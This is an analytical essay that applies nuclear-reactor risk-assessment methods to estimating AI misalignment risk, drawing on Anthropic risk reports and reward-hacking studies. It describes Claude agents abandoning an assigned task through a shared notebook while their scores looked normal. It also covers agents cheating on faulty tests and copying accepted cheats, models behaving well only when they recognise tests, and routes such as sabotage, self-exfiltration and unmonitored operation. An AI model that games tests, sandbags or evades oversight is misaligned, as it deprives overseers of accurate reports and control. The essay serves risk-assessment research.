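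The filter was meant to stop human misuse, but a check on a model's own actions could fail in the same way. Suppose the safeguard in the example is off 1% of the time and otherwise fails once in 10,000. Its average failure probability is then about 0.01, and the expected number of harmful events rises from 0.3 to 30, even if the agent's misbehaviour is unrelated to the outage. Tests done while the safeguard was running would not reveal this higher failure probability.

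### Assuming that the model will misbehave

The strictest screening value for propensity is 1. A developer who uses it assumes that the model misbehaves at every opportunity and asks which harms the other safeguards would still prevent. In the example, the expected number of harmful events becomes 1,000. To bring that number below one, the developer would need the safeguard to fail less than once in 10 million attempts, and showing this at 95% confidence would take about 30 million attempts without a failure.

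At the imaginary plant, the analyst could set H4 to 1 because the hardware kept sequence D rare whatever the operators did. The AI equivalent is a task in which the model lacks the access or the ability to do serious harm. If an agent can only read files, the developer does not need to know how often it would try to delete them. But Anthropic writes that limited access cannot by itself rule out any of the routes to serious harm that it examined for Claude Mythos Preview. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) makes a similar point about Anthropic's pilot report, saying that current models can already "do a lot of quite scary things" without monitoring.

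Anthropic's report lists six such routes and rates each reason for reassurance as weak or moderate. The table separates reasons to think the model would not try from reasons to think it would not succeed or do much damage.

| Route to harm | Reasons it would not try | Other protections |
|---|---|---|
| Doing deliberately poor work on safety research | Moderate, weak | Moderate, weak |
| Sabotaging selected safety research | Moderate | Moderate, weak |
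| Hiding weaknesses in code for later models to use | Moderate | Moderate, moderate |
| Corrupting the training data of later models | Moderate | Weak, weak |
| Copying itself out of the company | Moderate | Moderate, weak, weak |
| Running inside the company without oversight | Moderate, weak | Weak, weak |

If the developer sets propensity to 1, the middle column can be ignored. Four of the routes still have at least one moderate protection, but corrupting training data and running without oversight have only weak ones. Anthropic's low rating for those two routes therefore depends most on its belief that the model would not try them, so better evidence about propensity would be most useful there.

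A propensity of 1 may not be the worst case. Anthropic argues that if the model did very poor work often enough to damage safety research, the researchers who use it would notice. By that argument, a model that always did bad work would soon be caught, and one that did bad work in a twentieth of its tasks might do more damage overall. Setting H4 to 1 gave a true upper limit because nothing else in the risk model changed. With AI propensity, the chance of detection changes too, so the developer also has to try values below 1.

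### A rate with two likely values

An error factor suits a quantity whose plausible values cluster around a median, and an AI model's propensity may not be like that. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 95% chance that a model behaves in real use as it does in tests, with a misbehaviour rate of 1e-5. The developer also sees a 5% chance that the model behaves well only because it recognises the tests, and that its real rate is 0.5. Both figures are invented. The median is 1e-5, and the mean is

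(0.05 × 0.5) + (0.95 × 0.00001) = 0.025,

which is 2,500 times the median.

No error factor describes this distribution. The 95th percentile equals the median, 1e-5, so the error factor is 1, as though the developer had no doubt. If the chance of the bad case were 6% instead of 5%, the 95th percentile would jump to 0.5 and the error factor to 50,000. A lognormal distribution with the same median and mean has an error factor of about 670, but it gives only a 1% chance that the rate is above 0.1, while the developer puts that chance at 5%.

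The mean is no better as a summary, because the developer does not believe the rate is anywhere near 0.025. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues more generally that when losses have a long tail, researchers need to describe the tail rather than the average. Here are the two cases with 10 million opportunities and the independent safeguard from the earlier example.

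| Case | Chance | Misbehaviours | Harmful events |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model behaves as it does in tests | 95% | 100 | 0.01 |
| The model behaves well only in tests | 5% | 5 million | 500 |
| Average of the two | | 250,000 | 25 |

A decision-maker who sees only the average of 25 cannot tell that harm is unlikely but would be disastrous.

More tests of the same kind do not help. If the model recognises every test, it will pass 10,000 trials in either case, and the 5% stays at 5%. *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi's commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, argues that test recognition undermines an assessment most when the model is dangerous, which is the case the assessment needs to detect.

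Real use would separate the two cases much faster. At a rate of 0.5, ten real opportunities would produce at least one misbehaviour 99.9% of the time. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, used this kind of evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak. Its confidence rested partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. But this evidence is available only after release, and it covers only misbehaviour that somebody notices.

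In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". According to the blog post on the report, Anthropic said the evidence could still have supported "very low". In a system card the next month, Anthropic said it changed the rating because it had become more uncertain after the incidents in its cybersecurity tests. Similarly, the mean of a lognormal distribution rises when an analyst widens the error factor and keeps the median fixed.

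### Copies that fail together

Copies of an AI model all run on the same learned parameters, so an input that causes an error in one copy will probably cause it in the rest. In contrast, one reactor crew misreading a gauge does not cause every other crew to misread theirs. Suppose three copies check a piece of code, and each misses a dangerous change once in 100 times. If their errors were independent, all three would miss it once in a million times. If they always missed the same changes, all three would miss it once in 100 times.

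A joint floor of 1e-5 would leave that estimate 1,000 times too low. Developers know in advance the main common cause of failure for copies of one model, so it makes more sense to start from a single copy's failure rate and lower it only if tests show that the copies miss different flaws. A developer can test this by giving each copy the same planted flaws to find.

Copies can also influence one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six commercial models. The agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating, and their instructions forbade cheating. Agents based on one OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid also put agents based on that model into teams with a shared record of earlier work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's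 cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

THERP's formula for high dependence would raise a probability of 7% only to 54%, so the effect was stronger than high dependence. If four agents act independently, the chance that all four cheat is 0.07⁴, or about 1 in 42,000. If three of them act after seeing the first agent's cheat accepted, the chance is 0.07 × 0.94³, or about 1 in 17.

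A reliable safeguard did not make the agents' behavior independent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer checked the agents' code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The 172 agents who saw those cheats saw nearly all of them marked as rejected, but 59 still went on to cheat. A developer who counted only accepted cheats would have thought the reviewer was over 99% effective and missed that more than a third of these agents tried to cheat.

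The spread of cheating had limits. Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and nobody's work was marked as accepted. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating on the first problem reached only 12%. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. The results are enough to rule out assuming by default that agents misbehave independently, but the percentages should not be applied to other kinds of misbehaviour.

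Something similar happened at Anthropic without anyone planting it. The blog post on the August report describes a group of Claude agents searching for training data that seems harmless but makes a model misbehave. One agent became uneasy about the task, decided to stop looking for new techniques and wrote this in their shared notebook. Several others then did the same. Their automated scores stayed normal, and nobody noticed for three days, until someone looked into why progress was slow.

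In its April report, Anthropic argued that if information of this kind spread to hundreds of copies over a few days, a person would probably come across it. The notebook case partly supports that argument, because a person did find the entry, but only after the work had suffered. According to Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos was the only company risk report to discuss this kind of spread explicitly.

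### Importance and sensitivity without a full model

Importance measures require a total risk, and Anthropic's August report defines one. For each kind of misalignment, the risk is the probability that it occurs, times the harm it would do, times the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. thezvi accepts this as an "accounting identity", true by definition, but doubts that anyone can measure the three terms.

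The report's first claim is that current models are unlikely to be good at hiding what they do, and the report concedes that many of its later claims would fail if this one were false. In PSA terms, the failure of the first claim has a very high risk achievement worth, and we can rank it this way without numbers.

Shared assumptions also make it hard to combine the claims in a safety case. Murray and colleagues point out that high confidence in the overall conclusion requires extremely high confidence in every supporting claim, and that simple ways of combining the claims assume they are independent. Ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, have about a 60% chance of all being true. If all ten rest on one assumption, that chance may be as high as 95%, but if the assumption is wrong, all ten lose their support.

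Suppose a developer turned the labels in Anthropic's table of six routes into numbers, as Wong and colleagues did with the ratings for LaSalle. The next table gives the factor by which all the listed protections together would reduce the risk, for two choices of what "weak" and "moderate" mean. It assumes that the protections work independently and that the routes would be equally dangerous without them. Anthropic does not multiply its ratings in this way.

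| Route to harm | Weak = 2, moderate = 6 | Weak = 3, moderate = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupting training data | 24 | 45 |
| Running without oversight | 48 | 135 |
| Sabotaging selected research | 72 | 75 |
| Deliberately poor work | 144 | 225 |
| Copying itself out | 144 | 225 |
| Hiding weaknesses in code | 216 | 125 |

Corrupting training data is the least protected route on both scales, and would be on any scale where a moderate protection counts for more than a weak one. A developer could use this finding to decide where to add protection. The rest of the order is unreliable because it changes with the scale. Hiding weaknesses in code, for example, is the best protected route on the first scale and the third least protected on the second.

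Researchers have done a fuller analysis for human attackers who use AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) breaks down the increase in harm due to AI by risk factor and examines how much each factor contributes to the uncertainty. Together these serve much the same purpose as importance measures. The calculation is easier for these attacks because they follow known steps.

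Sensitivity studies also need a model that includes the right uncertainties. In the example with 10 million opportunities, raising the propensity bound tenfold gives 3 harmful events, and raising the safeguard's failure rate tenfold as well gives 30. Both results are far below the 1,500 events expected under high dependence. Assessors who use the workbook of Wisakanto and colleagues must record how sensitive each estimate is to its critical assumptions, but this helps only if they recognise independence as one of those assumptions.

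### Calling one model safer than another

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) defends numerical estimates partly because they make scenarios easier to compare and rank, but concedes that the estimates are "only as valid as their assumptions". The simplest way to compare two AI models is to give them the same test.

Suppose model A misbehaves twice in 10,000 trials and model B six times. If the two had the same true rate, A would do at least this much better than B about 14% of the time by luck. If the counts were 20 and 60 in 100,000 trials, luck would produce such a gap less than once in 100,000 times. The developer could then conclude that A is safer on this test. Whether A is safer in real use depends on several further conditions.

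The test has to distort both results in the same way. A suspicion of being tested affected the model's choices in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 32% for one earlier model. If the models never misbehaved when they had this suspicion, never had it in real use, and otherwise behaved as they would in real use, the test would show 57% of the newer model's real rate of misbehavior and 68% of the older one's. The ranking could then be wrong if the newer model's measured rate were lower than the older one's by less than about 16%, but a threefold difference would be too large to reverse. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that this correction may have the wrong sign for some models. Training one of the models on similar tests would also make the comparison unreliable.

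The ordering of models may change with the task. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated after seeing an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, while every OpenAI model was more likely to cheat after seeing one. But Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did, and warns that the ordering "may depend on the setting". The studies used different model versions, so both results could be right. A customer who ranked the two companies based on either study could still choose badly.

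The models must also get the same access and the same amount of work. A model that misbehaves half as often per opportunity but gets ten times as many opportunities will misbehave five times as often in total. Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, yet rated its risk higher than that of earlier models because it was more capable and people let it work with less supervision. The June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 rated the risk as very low, "though higher than for previous Sonnet models".

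Developers also compare new models with earlier ones instead of starting each assessment from scratch. In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic set out when its analysis of Claude Opus 4 would also cover a later model. The system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) argues that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose risk Anthropic had already rated as very low, and that it shows no new worrying tendencies. The NRC treats small changes to a plant in a similar way, but any mistake in the first rating carries over to the later one. The method also works only for small steps. Anthropic gave less weight to its experience with earlier models when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview, because the gain in ability over Claude Opus 4.6 was larger than in previous releases.

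### What carries over from reactors

The strongest argument for using the devices on AI models is that bounds and comparisons don't require a theory of why a model misbehaves. If the trials are representative and independent, the upper bound of 3e-4 in the example holds regardless of why the model behaved well. Human reliability analysts also had no good theory of error, but they lacked such trials because crews learn how to handle an accident by repeating it. A developer can run a model 3,000 times with no memory carried over between runs.

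Developers can easily run many trials, so they can also measure things that reactor analysts had to estimate by judgement, such as the level of dependence. A developer can deliberately make a model misbehave in a test and count how often the safeguard misses it. Vaid measured how one agent's cheating changed the next agent's behaviour. Developers can also check forecasts against real use within weeks, as Williams and colleagues did, whereas the emergencies that reactor analysts studied were rare and might never happen.

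The main argument against applying these devices to AI propensity is that an AI model has no equivalent of the fixed plant model behind a PSA. Engineers can divide a plant into pumps and valves with known connections, but Wisakanto and colleagues note that nobody can divide a neural network this way. They compare the task to modelling a control system "whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation".

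Unlike a valve, an agent can also react to safeguards, and Claude models have sometimes worked around restrictions. If an agent blocked on one route finds an unguarded one half the time, the safeguard prevents at most half the harm, however reliable it is on its own route. Multiplying the original risk by the safeguard's failure rate would then give a figure that is far too low.

The list of routes may be incomplete too, as it was for the operators at Three Mile Island. thezvi adds that the routes Anthropic lists are the ones it has already prepared for, so its success with them is weak evidence about a route nobody expected.

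These objections apply to some kinds of misbehaviour more than others. An agent that oversteps a permission because it is trying too hard to finish a job resembles an operator who takes a shortcut. These cases are fairly common and usually visible, so developers can count them, bound their rate and compare models. An agent that hides what it is doing, or behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested, resembles a saboteur. Bell and Swain left saboteurs out of human reliability analysis, and none of the devices was designed to estimate how likely sabotage is.
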